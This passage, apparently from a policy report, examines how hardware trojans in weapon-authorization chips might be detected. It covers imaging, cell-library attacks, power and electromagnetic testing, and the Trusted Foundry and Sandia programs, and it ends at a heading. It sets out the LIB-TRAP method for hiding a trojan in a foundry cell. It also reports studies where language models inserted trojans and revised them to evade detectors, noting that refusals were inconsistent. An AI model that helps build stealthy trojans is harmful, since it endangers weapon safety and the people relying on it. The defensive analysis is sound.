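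Photographing a second chip also helps with dust, since specks are unlikely to land on the same cell on both chips. It doesn't help with look-alike cells, which will appear correct on every chip.

The argument fails if the attacker alters only some of the chips. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, describe a foundry that makes a second mask and uses it for only part of a batch. They argue that this would make sense when the gain exceeded the cost of the extra mask, and they give interference with military operations as an example. If a buyer photographs five chips at random from a large batch, the chance of including an altered one depends on how many there are:

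| Share of chips altered | Chance that five chips include an altered one |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| Half | 97% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 4%, or one wafer in 25 | 18% |
| 1% | 5% |

Photographing more chips soon becomes impractical. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015), a proposal for chips that check themselves for trojans, concludes that destructive inspection works only when the attacker has altered a high percentage of the chips. If 50 chips in a batch of 100,000 contain the trojan, the buyer has to destroy nearly 9% of the batch for a 99% chance of finding one.

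A buyer can do better by sampling one chip from each wafer instead of choosing at random. If the attacker altered whole wafers, the sample is certain to include an altered chip. Imaging one chip from each of 25 wafers, at 36 hours per chip, would take 900 hours, or more than five weeks of continuous microscope time. The buyer also has to know which wafer each chip came from, and the obvious source is the foundry. A buyer who received the wafers uncut would not have to rely on the foundry's records.

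Sampling also fails if a distributor or repair depot swaps the chips later, even if photographs showed that the five sampled chips were clean. The buyer needs a reliable record of who has held the chips since the sample was taken.

Some changes wouldn't appear in these photographs even if the buyer inspected every chip. Dopant-level trojans, for example, don't move the vias. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes these trojans as extremely difficult to find in large, modern designs, even with advanced imaging.

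The comparison also does not cover the upper layers of wiring, so an attacker could reroute a wire there without altering any cell. Ashok and colleagues exclude such changes from their own study because they argue that small changes in wiring cannot produce a complex attack that electrical tests would miss. That seems reasonable for a trojan with a long trigger. A simpler change, such as disconnecting the check from the firing circuit, should show up in a test with an invalid order.

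Inspecting every chip without damaging it would solve the sampling problem. X-rays can produce detailed three-dimensional images of a chip, but Dorschel and colleagues note that this has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared light passes through silicon, and imaging with it requires much simpler equipment, but the images are less detailed.

### When the cell library is altered

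Both studies assume that the layout is clean. Designers, however, usually draw it with a library of standard cells from the foundry or another supplier. If that supplier has hidden a trojan in a cell, the designer will unknowingly build the trojan into the layout.

Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *LIB-TRAP*, describe how a foundry could do this with a buffer:

1. The foundry draws a buffer with an extra input that can force its output to 1.
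2. It disables the extra input, so that the cell behaves like a normal buffer, and puts this version into the library it gives to customers. The size, speed and power figures in the library describe the altered cell.
3. The designer builds a chip with the library. Everything matches the figures supplied.
4. During fabrication, the foundry replaces one of the dormant buffers with an active version, whose extra input connects to a nearby wire. That wire becomes the trigger.

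In a 32-nanometre library, the altered buffer was 12.5% larger than the original. A designer who knew the original size would find this suspicious, but the library lists only the larger size. If the buffer carried an authorization component's accept bit, forcing its output to 1 would cause a false accept.

*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* puts the trigger inside the cell as well. The altered cell gives a wrong output after a rare sequence of inputs. Altering ten cells in an encryption circuit of about 160,000 gates increased its area by only 0.03%. The trojans in all four test circuits escaped detection by up to 100,000 random inputs, by statistical tests aimed at rare events, by machine learning, and by software that checks whether two circuits are equivalent.

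That result is less surprising given that the methods examined which cells the design uses and how they connect, but not the inside of any cell. The trojan changes neither the choice of cells nor their connections.

Neither study had a chip made from an altered cell library or tried photographing one, but it's fairly clear what would happen. The inspector's software learns what a buffer looks like from the other buffers on the chip. If they all contain the same extra transistor, the software will treat it as normal. Comparing the photographs with the cell's layout wouldn't help either, because the layout came from the same altered library. Banning look-alike cells wouldn't prevent the attack, since the altered cell doesn't have to resemble any other type.

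An inspector's only chance of catching the *LIB-TRAP* attack is to find the connection the foundry must make to the extra input during fabrication, which isn't in the designer's layout. Photographs of the wiring might show it, but photographs of the cells from behind might not. If the complete trojan is already in the library, however, the finished chip matches its layout exactly.

The library is a better place to look because it typically contains only hundreds of cell types, while a chip contains hundreds of thousands of cells. Engineers could work out each type's circuit from its drawing and confirm that it performs only its stated function. A buffer is a very simple circuit, so an extra input should stand out. Once they trust the library, photographs can show whether the foundry used those cells on the chip. This requires the foundry's internal drawings of its cells, which not every customer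 gets, so a buyer of authorization components would have to demand them before choosing the foundry.

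## Testing finished chips without a trusted reference

Imaging requires the chip's layout and destroys the chip. The buyer of a commercial authorization chip usually has neither the layout nor a trusted reference (a chip known to be clean, also called a golden chip), and wants to install the tested chip in a weapon. This is normal in defense, where most chips are commercial parts (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, *COVERT*, 2026).

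The buyer can still run programs on the chip and measure it from outside. Three studies from 2026 tried different ways of doing this, and each method works better once a trojan is active. A logic gate draws a pulse of current whenever it switches. An active payload switches gates, changes the chip's timing or corrupts its output, while a dormant trojan may do almost nothing a tester could notice.

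### Making rare events happen

COVERT tries to set off the trojan during testing by causing the rare events that attackers tend to use as triggers. A buyer can't look inside a commercial processor to find these events. But processors with the same instruction set (the list of commands a processor understands) share many rare events, and some of them have public designs. The method has four steps:

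1. Hasan and colleagues ran ordinary programs on a simulation of an open-source processor, the mor1kx Cappuccino, and noted which signals rarely changed.
2. Software traced each of these signals back through the design, and a language model described the event behind it, such as a misaligned memory access.
3. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a short program to cause the event. If the program failed, the system returned the error and the model tried again.
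4. The researchers ran the finished programs on two other processors. Marocchino has the same instruction set but works differently inside. PicoRV32 has a different instruction set, so the model had to translate some of the code.

Both of these processors were also open designs running in simulation. The researchers treated them as sealed commercial chips while writing the tests, then looked inside to count the events:

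| Processor and part | Rare events | Events the programs caused |
|---|---|---|
| Marocchino, fetching instructions | 78 | 62 (79%) |
| Marocchino, decoding instructions | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| Marocchino, arithmetic | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Marocchino, memory access | 107 | 85 (79%) |
| Marocchino, control | 86 | 74 (86%) |
| PicoRV32, whole processor | 101 | 86 (85%) |

For triggers that need several events, coverage ranged from about 60% in instruction fetching to nearly 100% in decoding and arithmetic.

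These figures are counts of possible triggers that fired, not of trojans that a tester caught, and the study gives no false-alarm rate. On a real chip, the tester would also have to notice the payload, perhaps by comparing each program's results with those from a simulator. A payload that only leaked a key would not change the results.

Hasan and colleagues also left out of the count any signal that never changed while the ordinary programs ran, though an attacker would find those signals especially attractive as triggers. Their tests include division by zero, so they might reach the wire that A2 used, but reaching it once would not trigger A2. If the trigger is a secret 64-bit value in an order, causing every rare event in the processor won't supply it.

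### Electromagnetic measurements

Another approach is to compare a chip with itself. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) recorded a chip's radio emissions while it repeated the same operation on different inputs. If a trojan is active in some of the runs, the recordings should fall into two groups.

The researchers tested a clean version and four trojan-infected versions of a circuit running AES, a standard encryption method, on one FPGA board. Software turned each recording into a picture of its energy at different times and frequencies. An image-recognition network reduced each picture to a set of numbers, and a clustering program used these to sort the recordings into groups. The researchers treat a chip as suspicious if two groups fit the recordings clearly better than one and the second group holds at least 20%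 of them.

| Version | Recordings in the second group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | Not suspicious |
| Leaks the key, stays on once triggered | 49.5% | Suspicious |
| Leaks the key, triggered twice | 39.7% | Suspicious |
| Turns off encryption for one input value | 21.2% | Suspicious, moderate confidence |
| Turns off encryption for several input values | 35.2% | Suspicious |

All five verdicts were right, but one clean design on one board is too little to establish a false-alarm rate.

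The 20% threshold is a serious weakness. Tahghigh and Salmani say a triggered trojan may appear in only 2% to 5% of recordings, and their rule would pass such a chip. Their own trojans were active far more often because they knew the triggers and supplied them.

Even so, one of the four barely failed the test. The researchers report that the trojan with a single trigger value was active in 106 of 1,000 encryptions (about 11%), yet the software put 21% of the recordings in the second group. It had apparently misplaced many normal recordings, and without that error the chip would have passed.

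A clean signature verifier could also produce two groups, for example if it stopped early on malformed orders. The tester would have to choose orders that all take the same path through the calculation.

### Power measurements for every incoming chip

Thummala and colleagues wanted a test quick enough for every chip in a shipment. Their neural network learns normal power use and flags recordings that differ, so it needs no examples of trojans. But the training recordings must come from authenticated clean chips, which many buyers don't have. If the chips used for training came from an altered batch, the network would learn the trojan's effect on power use as normal.

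The researchers tested a microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory, of a type that could control the arming of a drone's motors. They altered its software rather than its silicon, so the results are only indirect evidence about hardware trojans. They made 2,000 recordings with the original software and 2,000 with a version containing four malicious changes. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of clean recordings, it flagged 93.2% of the altered ones. At 5%, it flagged 97.1%. They then tried each change separately:

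| Change | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation if the input starts with a certain byte | 100% | 100% |
| Delay after encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in the output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that the test never used | 0% | 0% |

The researchers included the hidden command to show that the test covers only code that runs during it. An authorization chip with an undocumented command like the ProASIC3's could also pass if the command didn't run during the test.

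But if the unused command had no effect on power use, about 5% of these recordings should have been flagged by chance at the looser setting, not zero. Something else, such as drift in the equipment, may have differed between the sets of recordings, and that could have affected the other results too.

The false-alarm rates are per recording, not per chip. Every recording came from one microcontroller in one session, and the researchers set the thresholds using 400 clean recordings from that same microcontroller. Clean chips differ slightly, so false alarms would probably be more common across a shipment. Thummala and colleagues say the method still needs testing on more devices.

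A buyer would also have to retrain the network for each type of chip and each test program. That is less of a burden for an authorization component, which does one job and may rarely need new software.

### What a dormant trojan leaves to measure

Part of a dormant trojan may keep running. A counter driven by the chip's clock, for example, draws current at regular intervals. Even idle gates leak a little current.

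In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) looked for these traces in public power recordings of eight key-leaking trojans in AES circuits on FPGAs. They split each recording into its component frequencies, so that a regular rhythm would show up as a peak. Their software classified 89.6% of recordings correctly when the trojans were dormant and 92.3% when they were active.

For dormant trojans, accuracy ranged from 77.3% for one that leaked the key through small changes in leakage current to 100% for one with a constantly running counter. Guessing would score about 50%, because the clean and altered recordings were similar in number.

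A buyer would struggle to repeat this. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate model for each trojan, using recordings of that trojan and of a clean circuit. The recordings for each trojan came from a single FPGA at 25°C. When they added artificial variation to imitate differences between chips, average accuracy on dormant trojans fell to 80.4% at the highest level they tried.

Older methods measure leakage current more directly. Some measure it at several power connections at once, which requires calibration on many chips. Others use sensors built into the chip, which requires the designer's cooperation. Neither approach is likely to find a trojan as small as A2, because ordinary differences between clean chips would probably hide its leakage.

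### Software that searches the design

The buyer of a custom chip can also search the design before production and could find a trojan in a block bought from another firm.

Many detectors learn from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with mostly hand-made trojans. Its largest circuits have tens of thousands of gates, while a modern chip can have hundreds of millions. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, trained three leading detectors on Trust-Hub and tried them on seven other designs, the largest with 9.7 million connections:

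- HW2VEC couldn't process the four largest designs. From the second-smallest design onwards, it did no better than chance on the rarest signals.
- Netwise processed all seven but became less sensitive on the four largest.
- NetVGE did best, with an accuracy of 49% to 70%. It found parts of the affected regions but not the exact trigger.

Netwise and NetVGE came from the same research group as the study.

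A trigger may connect to its payload through a long chain of gates. Detectors that examine only small neighbourhoods of the circuit, or that divide a large circuit into pieces that fit in memory, can miss this connection.

The test was deliberately hard. The trojans were of types the detectors had not seen, and the software that placed them favoured spots where they would be difficult to detect. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a larger design from that of an unfamiliar trojan, but it shows that a high score on Trust-Hub is poor evidence that a detector will work on a real chip.

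The same researchers' next detector does better on large designs. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) ranks the parts of a circuit by how unusual their connections are, using only the design under test. In a design with 9.87 million nodes, the top 10% of the ranking contained 90% of the trojan nodes. An engineer would still have nearly a million nodes to inspect, although finding one trojan node could lead to the rest. In a circuit with only 3,557 nodes, the top 10% contained just 10% of the trojan nodes, no better than a random choice.

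Software can also score well by recognizing the particular trojans in a benchmark. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) presents simple rules for the ten trojan types in a 2025 contest organized by Cadence, a maker of chip design software. One rule looks for a NOR gate that feeds exactly two OR gates. The rules scored 2.957 out of 3 on the contest's altered designs and beat a language model trained on the contest's examples, but they would probably miss other types of trojan.

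### Language models that insert and find trojans

Language models can now write trojans into design code. In *CITADEL*, Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to insert 15 trojans into five designs, with a person choosing the type of weakness and the location. All 15 worked when deliberately triggered and stayed hidden through 100,000 random tests. This is a weak test of stealth, since a verifier that checks 10,000 signatures a second would process that many inputs in ten seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were less reliable, and some models refused the task.

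Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanGYM*, let several models revise their trojans after a detector had caught them. Up to 68.75% of the trojans then escaped detection. The researchers also improved the detector, which then caught 60% of the hardest set, up from 0%. They did not use GPT-5 because they expected it to refuse, but the use of GPT-5 in CITADEL suggests that refusals are not a dependable safeguard.

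These attacks require access to the design code, so the threat comes from contractors and suppliers of purchased blocks rather than from foundry workers. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and a current model would probably do better if it didn't refuse the request.

Language models can also help defenders. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a detector that uses a language model's numerical representation of design code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of trojans caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99%. Such scores depend heavily on the test set. *TrojanLoC*, for example, uses more than 17,000 designs with trojans that GPT-4.1 wrote in four categories. A detector trained and tested on one model's trojans may learn patterns specific to that model and do worse on a trojan from another model or a skilled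 engineer.

### What to do with a flagged chip

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if altered chips are rare. Suppose that 1 chip in 10,000 is altered, and that a test catches 95% of altered chips and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Nobody knows the true share of altered chips, so the first number is only an illustration. In a million chips:

| | Altered | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
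| Passed | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The chance that a flagged chip is altered is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%,

or about 1 in 106. There are about 105 false alarms for every altered chip the test catches. The test is still useful, because only about 1 in 198,000 of the chips that pass is altered, compared with 1 in 10,000 before testing.

A flag is therefore weak evidence against a particular chip, but the tester should still keep that chip out of the weapon. Thummala and colleagues recommend quarantining flagged chips and then examining them by X-ray or destructive analysis. Quarantine removes only about 1% of the buyer's stock, but examining every flagged chip would take a laboratory almost 28 years at one chip a day.

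A different kind of test can shorten the list. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, it will leave about 190 chips, of which 90 are altered. Repeating the first test is much less useful, because a clean chip with slightly unusual power use will probably fail again.

The tester should also count the flags in each lot. A lot of 1,000 clean chips should produce about ten. If a lot of that size produces 40, the chips may contain a trojan, the manufacturer may have changed its process, or the test equipment may be faulty. After checking the equipment, the tester should open some of the flagged chips and compare them with unflagged chips of the same type, preferably from other lots. If this confirms a trojan, the buyer should withdraw the whole lot, including the chips that passed, because the test misses one altered chip in 20.

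## Trusted Foundry and the nuclear weapons fab at Sandia

Testing finished chips produces many false alarms and misses a few altered chips. The US government has long relied instead on controlling who makes the chips. Under DoD's Trusted Foundry program, accredited suppliers with security clearances make custom chips for defense. The government has tighter control at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, where lab staff design and make custom chips for nuclear weapons in a government-owned fab (chip factory).

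### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

In 1990 the US National Security Agency (NSA) opened its own chip plant, which National Semiconductor ran. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) traces the Trusted Foundry program to 2003, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. DoD and the NSA started the program in 2004 and relied on IBM for advanced chips. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) testified to Congress for GAO that IBM was the only US-based company able to meet the need.

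Relying on IBM alone was a known risk. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, found that DoD had no overall vision of the chips it would need and dealt with supply problems as they arose. The board urged immediate action. DoD opened the program to other suppliers in 2006, and by August 2014 it had 63 besides IBM, 15 of which could fabricate chips. But contractors made little use of them, mainly because none had IBM's technology.

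In October 2014 IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them, according to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), the findings of a panel led by the Air Force's chief scientist. US regulators approved the deal, which closed in July 2015. Mak told Congress that DoD had no near-term alternative to the former IBM plants.

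The NSA had handed the whole program to DoD by 2016. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a DoD agency that specializes in chips, now runs it. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that in 2017 the government still had only one fab for its advanced trusted chips, which could make nothing smaller than 32 nm.

GlobalFoundries decided in 2018 to stop developing processes below 12 nm, for commercial reasons that DoD could do little about. In 2019 it agreed to sell its former IBM plant in East Fishkill, New York, to the company now called onsemi. DMEA accredited the plant under its new owner in 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024).

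### What accreditation requires

DMEA accredits particular services at particular sites. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017), for example, lists GlobalFoundries' Vermont plant as a mask maker, foundry, post-processor and broker, but a General Dynamics office in Arizona only as a designer and broker. Other suppliers package chips, test them, or combine several customers' designs on one wafer to share the cost. The Potomac Institute, a research group near Washington, calls the name "Trusted Foundry" a misnomer because the program covers much more than foundries.

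*Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023) reports that the program had 83 accredited suppliers in September 2023, including 16 foundries. The suppliers held 193 accreditations in total. A buyer who wants protection from design to delivery has to use an accredited supplier at every step or hire an accredited broker to arrange the whole chain.

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* gives four things that a trusted source must do:

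- Keep a documented chain of custody for the chips.
- Make sure there is no reasonable threat of a break in supply.
- Prevent anyone from modifying or tampering with the chips, on purpose or by accident.
- Stop unauthorized people from reverse engineering the chips or looking for weaknesses in them.

A supplier's site and staff need security clearances, which another DoD agency grants at DMEA's request. Suppliers log the movements of people and materials and keep the materials in sight. DMEA reviews each accreditation every year.

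Much of the Trusted Foundry Program protects secrets, and Coleman's panel found that the program assumes a chip's integrity without verifying it. A government page still presents the program to weapons buyers as protection against "backdoor access or other deliberate mischief".

Accreditation probably makes sabotage harder. An outsider would struggle to reach the masks, and the logs would help investigators find out who had handled them. But one insider with access to the layout files could swap look-alike cells, and clearances make a hostile insider less likely but don't rule one out.

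A chip from an accredited plant may also have been made without this protection. GlobalFoundries offers ordinary commercial production, production that meets export controls, and the trusted service. The buyer has to order the trusted service to get the protection.

### Which chips the rule covers

DoD Instruction 5200.44, first issued in 2012, sets out when defense buyers must use accredited suppliers. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). It covers national security systems, which in US law include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also lists nuclear weapons, their command systems and missile defense.

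Within those systems, the requirement to use an accredited supplier applies only to custom chips. The consequences for an authorization component depend on how its designers build it:

| Type of chip | Must an accredited supplier make it? |
|---|---|
| Custom chip | Yes, unless a senior official approves another source |
| FPGA | No |
| COTS part | No |

Under the instruction, an FPGA or COTS part in a critical role still needs a level of assurance that matches its function, but the program office has much more freedom to decide how to provide it. A contractor that found the accredited suppliers too slow or expensive could therefore put the authorization check on an FPGA. This would make it harder for the foundry to target the accept bit, but the buyer would then depend on a commercial design that might contain a hidden access function, like the one in the ProASIC3.

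Chesebrough points out that the instruction binds DoD offices but not contractors. The office buying a weapon has to write the requirement into the contract, and the main contractor has to pass it on to whichever subcontractor orders the chip.

### How waivers work

If no accredited supplier is available, the head of the military department or agency buying the weapon can approve another source. That official must first consider a list of factors that includes intelligence about the supplier, the results of vulnerability tests, and ways to reduce the risk, but does not include saving money or time.

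Blessing writes that DoD has nevertheless often waived the use of trusted suppliers for financial or scheduling reasons, though he gives no count. But when the developers of a new military GPS receiver couldn't find a suitable chip process at an accredited plant, the Pentagon turned down their requests for an exception. They had to make a detailed case for using a commercial foundry, and it took them more than two years to get access to the technology they needed.

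A second instruction, the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), gives buyers more options. It still directs them to get custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available". But to meet DoD's chip needs in general, they may use accredited suppliers, evidence about the chip and its production, or another method that the head of their department approves.

The new instruction doesn't define "available", so a program could argue that a supplier is unavailable because it has a two-year waiting list or its process uses too much power. That argument would be weak for an authorization chip, because a signature verifier can use an old process and several accredited foundries have one.

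### How much the program supplies

DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process on March 31, 2023. The plant that runs it, in Malta, New York, has Category 1A status, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*. GlobalFoundries describes this as the highest level of accredited security. Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit a more advanced process, and there is no public sign that DMEA has accredited one since. In November 2025 Blessing still described GlobalFoundries' supply to DoD as 12 nm and larger.

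In September 2023 DoD signed a ten-year, $3.1 billion contract with GlobalFoundries and paid $17.3 million up front, as Munoz, in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*, reported. Spread evenly, the contract is worth $310 million a year. (GlobalFoundries counts it as the third ten-year contract in a row. Since the company took over the trusted plants only in 2015, the count must go back to IBM.)

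There is no public figure for the share of defense chips that comes through the program. Coleman's panel says only that the "vast majority" of DoD's purchases don't use the trusted supply chain. Most of those chips are COTS parts, which the requirement never covered, but some custom chips also come from unaccredited suppliers.

DoD can do little to change this by spending more. Governments account for about 2% of semiconductor demand, according to industry figures that Chesebrough cites. The National Academies report that leading chip companies sometimes avoid defense business, because DoD wants many different chips in small numbers and wants them for decades.

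### Intel and the Secure Enclave

DoD has turned to Intel for chips more advanced than 12 nm. The Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes-Commercial program (RAMP-C), which ran from 2021 to July 2026, was a clear break with the Trusted Foundry model. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes its aim as showing that DoD could use the most advanced technology securely without depending on a closed, high-security factory.

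In the first of RAMP-C's three phases, Intel developed the Intel 18A manufacturing process, along with the design tools and ready-made circuit blocks that customers would need. In the second, it signed up commercial companies and defense contractors. In the third, it made and tested early prototypes of the contractors' products.

Intel announced that the program had produced "validated prototypes" and was ready for large-scale production. The announcement doesn't include the number of designs or the share of chips that worked. It also doesn't state whether anyone compared the finished chips with their layouts, so it is weak evidence that the chips are free of trojans.

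Secure Enclave is a $3 billion program to produce advanced chips in the United States for the military. Congress funded it through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and Intel received the first award in September 2024. Intel calls the result "trusted manufacturing", but it hasn't announced a DMEA accreditation for its 18A process. Until DMEA accredits the process, a weapons program would presumably need its department head's approval to buy a custom 18A chip.

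Secure Enclave gives DoD access to far more powerful chips, which matters for the processors that recognize targets. It also makes DoD dependent on one company again. Blessing warns that Intel might drop 18A or that its manufacturing business might fail commercially, and that DoD is unprepared for either. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, paying partly with money it had already promised for Secure Enclave. The stake gives the government a financial interest in Intel's survival but doesn't commit Intel to running any particular process for as long as a weapon stays in service.

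### The chips inside nuclear weapons

Sandia's fab is part of the Microsystems Engineering, Science and Applications (MESA) complex, which covers about 400,000 square feet. More than 650 people worked there in 2016. Sandia has supplied custom chips for the nuclear stockpile since 1975, according to its 2007 fact sheet *Microsystems Engineering for Strategic Applications (MESA)*.

The fact sheet says these chips are made in a government plant because the numbers are too small for a private company to make a profit and the security requirements for a nuclear warhead are too strict. The chips also have to keep working through the radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion. Sandia Lab News' *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security* quotes the laboratory's director, Laura McGill, calling MESA "the nation's only source" of trusted chips with this level of protection.

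Public documents connect MESA with four types of nuclear weapon:

| Weapon | Chips from MESA |
|---|---|
| W76-1, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles | All the custom chips, including the digital controller |
| B61, a bomb that aircraft drop | Custom chips for the program to extend its life |
| W88, another submarine missile warhead | Chips for the arming, fuzing and firing system |
| W87, a warhead for land-based missiles | Chips for the arming and fuzing assembly |

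The fact sheet describes Permafrost, the W76-1's controller, as the brains of the warhead. It also reports that the Navy looked for other suppliers and found none that could meet the requirements.

*Microelectronics Overview*, a Sandia presentation by Sanchez and Molley (2016), put MESA's output at 1,000 wafers a year. By then the fab had delivered more than 30,000 radiation-hardened custom chips and more than 150,000 simpler parts made from materials other than silicon. Its production process was 350 nm, a generation that commercial chip makers introduced in the 1990s, and it was developing a 180 nm process. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Microelectronics Commons Partnerships and Capabilities* now lists both as in production.

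Sandia's fab is a DMEA-accredited trusted foundry. Sandia can design, fabricate, package and test a chip, and investigate its failures, at the same complex. This gives outsiders far fewer chances to access the design or the chip than the usual route through several companies.

### How close the precedent is

The 2007 fact sheet says Sandia's chips help maintain the "safety, security, and use control" of the nuclear stockpile. Use control refers to the features that let authorized people use a weapon and stop or delay anyone else. An authorization component has the same purpose, so MESA is the closest public precedent for making one. It shows that the US government has judged some chips in this role too important to buy on the open market.

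The comparison has limits. The fact sheet credits the chips as a group, without identifying which ones handle use control. No public source shows that any of them verifies a digital signature. Older permissive action links check a code, and the details of newer ones are secret. Sandia also uses a government fab partly because its chips must withstand radiation, which a drone's designers could mostly ignore.

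The documents also don't explain how Sandia would catch an insider. Rekhi and colleagues rank collusion between insiders in design, integration and manufacturing as the worst case, and MESA brings all three under one employer. This makes it easier to vet everyone and record what they do, but also easier for a hostile employee to meet colleagues from the other stages. It would be reassuring if people outside MESA reviewed the designs and photographed a few finished chips. Sandia may well do this already, but it hasn't published a description.

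### Whether this would work for cheap weapons

An autonomous drone may cost a few thousand dollars, and an army may want 100,000 of them a year. MESA might be able to make a signature verifier for each one, because a verifier is a small circuit and one wafer holds many of them. That would still be a large increase in output, since MESA had delivered only about 30,000 custom silicon chips in total by 2016.

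The A2 test chip gives a rough idea of the size. It contained a whole processor and measured 2.1 square millimetres at 65 nm. If the area grows with the square of the node's size, the same chip at 180 nm would take up

2.1 × (180/65)² ≈ 16 square millimetres.

MESA's silicon fab now uses wafers 200 millimetres across. Allowing for waste at the edges, and assuming that 70% of the chips work, 100,000 chips would need this many wafers:

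| Process | Area of one chip | Working chips per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 16 mm² | about 1,290 | about 78 |
| 350 nm | 61 mm² | about 320 | about 311 |

At 180 nm, this would use about 8% of 1,000 wafers a year. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that wafer capacity would not be the main obstacle. MESA would still have to package and test the chips, and give priority to nuclear weapons. A commercial trusted foundry could produce the chips even more easily.

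Making a chip in large numbers also makes it cheaper. DMEA spent $32.4 million maintaining its own small foundry between January 2014 and June 2019, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. The foundry served only five requests from DoD customers in that time, at about $6.5 million each. Upkeep came to roughly $5.9 million a year. With the same upkeep, a foundry making 1,000 chips a year would spend $5,900 per chip on it, and one making 100,000 would spend $59.

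That excludes the cost of design, wafers, packaging and testing. Still, $59 would add only about 3% to the price of a $2,000 drone. A separate custom chip for every type of weapon would be expensive, so DoD would do better to put one standard authorization chip in many types.

Modifying a commercial plant to handle classified work could cost much more. Coleman's panel heard estimates from $200 million to $5 billion and considered none of them credible without further analysis. But a verifier holds no secret key, so DoD might be able to leave the verifier's design unclassified and avoid much of this cost.

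One standard chip would also concentrate the risk, because if someone altered its mask, every weapon that used it could have the same trojan. But it would be much easier to spare samples for photographing, which destroys them. Losing five chips out of 100,000 hardly matters, whereas MESA may make only a few thousand chips for a warhead program and need nearly all of them.

MESA's old processes would suit a verifier, even one that used the quantum-resistant method ML-DSA. An ML-DSA verifier would need more memory because the signatures are 2,420 to 4,627 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for a common older method, but that is still a modest amount for a 180 nm chip.

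The main drawback is that the check would have to be a separate chip. An autonomous weapon probably needs a much more advanced processor to recognize targets, and neither MESA nor an accredited foundry can currently make leading-edge processors. The designers would have to wire the weapon so that this processor could reach the firing circuit only through the authorization chip.

Depending on one site would be harder to accept for cheap weapons than it is for warheads. If a fire closed MESA for a year, existing warheads would keep their chips, though life-extension programs would slip. A country losing thousands of drones a week would have no authorization chips for new ones once its stock ran out, and commanders might well then ask for drones without the check. DoD could reduce the danger by storing a year's supply of chips, which would be cheap at this size, or by qualifying a second accredited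 foundry to make the same design.

Sandia's example is least helpful for protecting chips after they leave the factory. Nuclear warheads are kept under guard, and few people ever open one. Cheap drones would pass through contractors' assembly lines, warehouses, front-line units and improvised repair shops, where someone could replace the authorization chip with a fake or change the public key it relies on. A more secure foundry would not prevent that. Soldiers would need a way to check in the field that each weapon still had its original chip and the right key.

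## Quantifiable assurance and the Air Force review of 2023

The Trusted Foundry program depends on vetting the people who handle a chip. DoD has also been developing a method, at first called quantifiable assurance, for judging a chip's integrity from data about its design and production.

Chip factories already keep detailed records, because small variations in a process can ruin the chips. Quantifiable assurance lets someone outside the factory search those records for signs of tampering. Coleman's panel, which reviewed the effort in 2023, gives these examples:

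- An unexpected delay may mean that someone had time to tamper with a batch of wafers.
- A process deviation may mean that the factory treated one customer's batch differently from the others.
- Overproduction may mean that someone is making extra copies of the chip without the customer's permission.

The method covers design too. Engineers can, for example, arrange the layout in ways that prevent trojans or make them easier to detect.

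Only some attacks would leave traces in the factory's records. If someone made a second mask and used it for part of a batch, the records might show the extra mask or the time it took to change over. If someone swapped a few cells in the layout file before the foundry made any masks, every wafer would go through the normal steps at the normal speed. To catch that, the customer would have to compare the mask data with the original layout or photograph finished chips.

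The foundry also supplies the records. It has to be willing to share them, and an insider who can edit them could hide a delay or a few extra wafers.

The panel expects the data to add little at old plants without automation. The buyer of an authorization component may therefore have to choose between a modern plant with plentiful data and an older one whose chips are easier to inspect.

### The GPS chip

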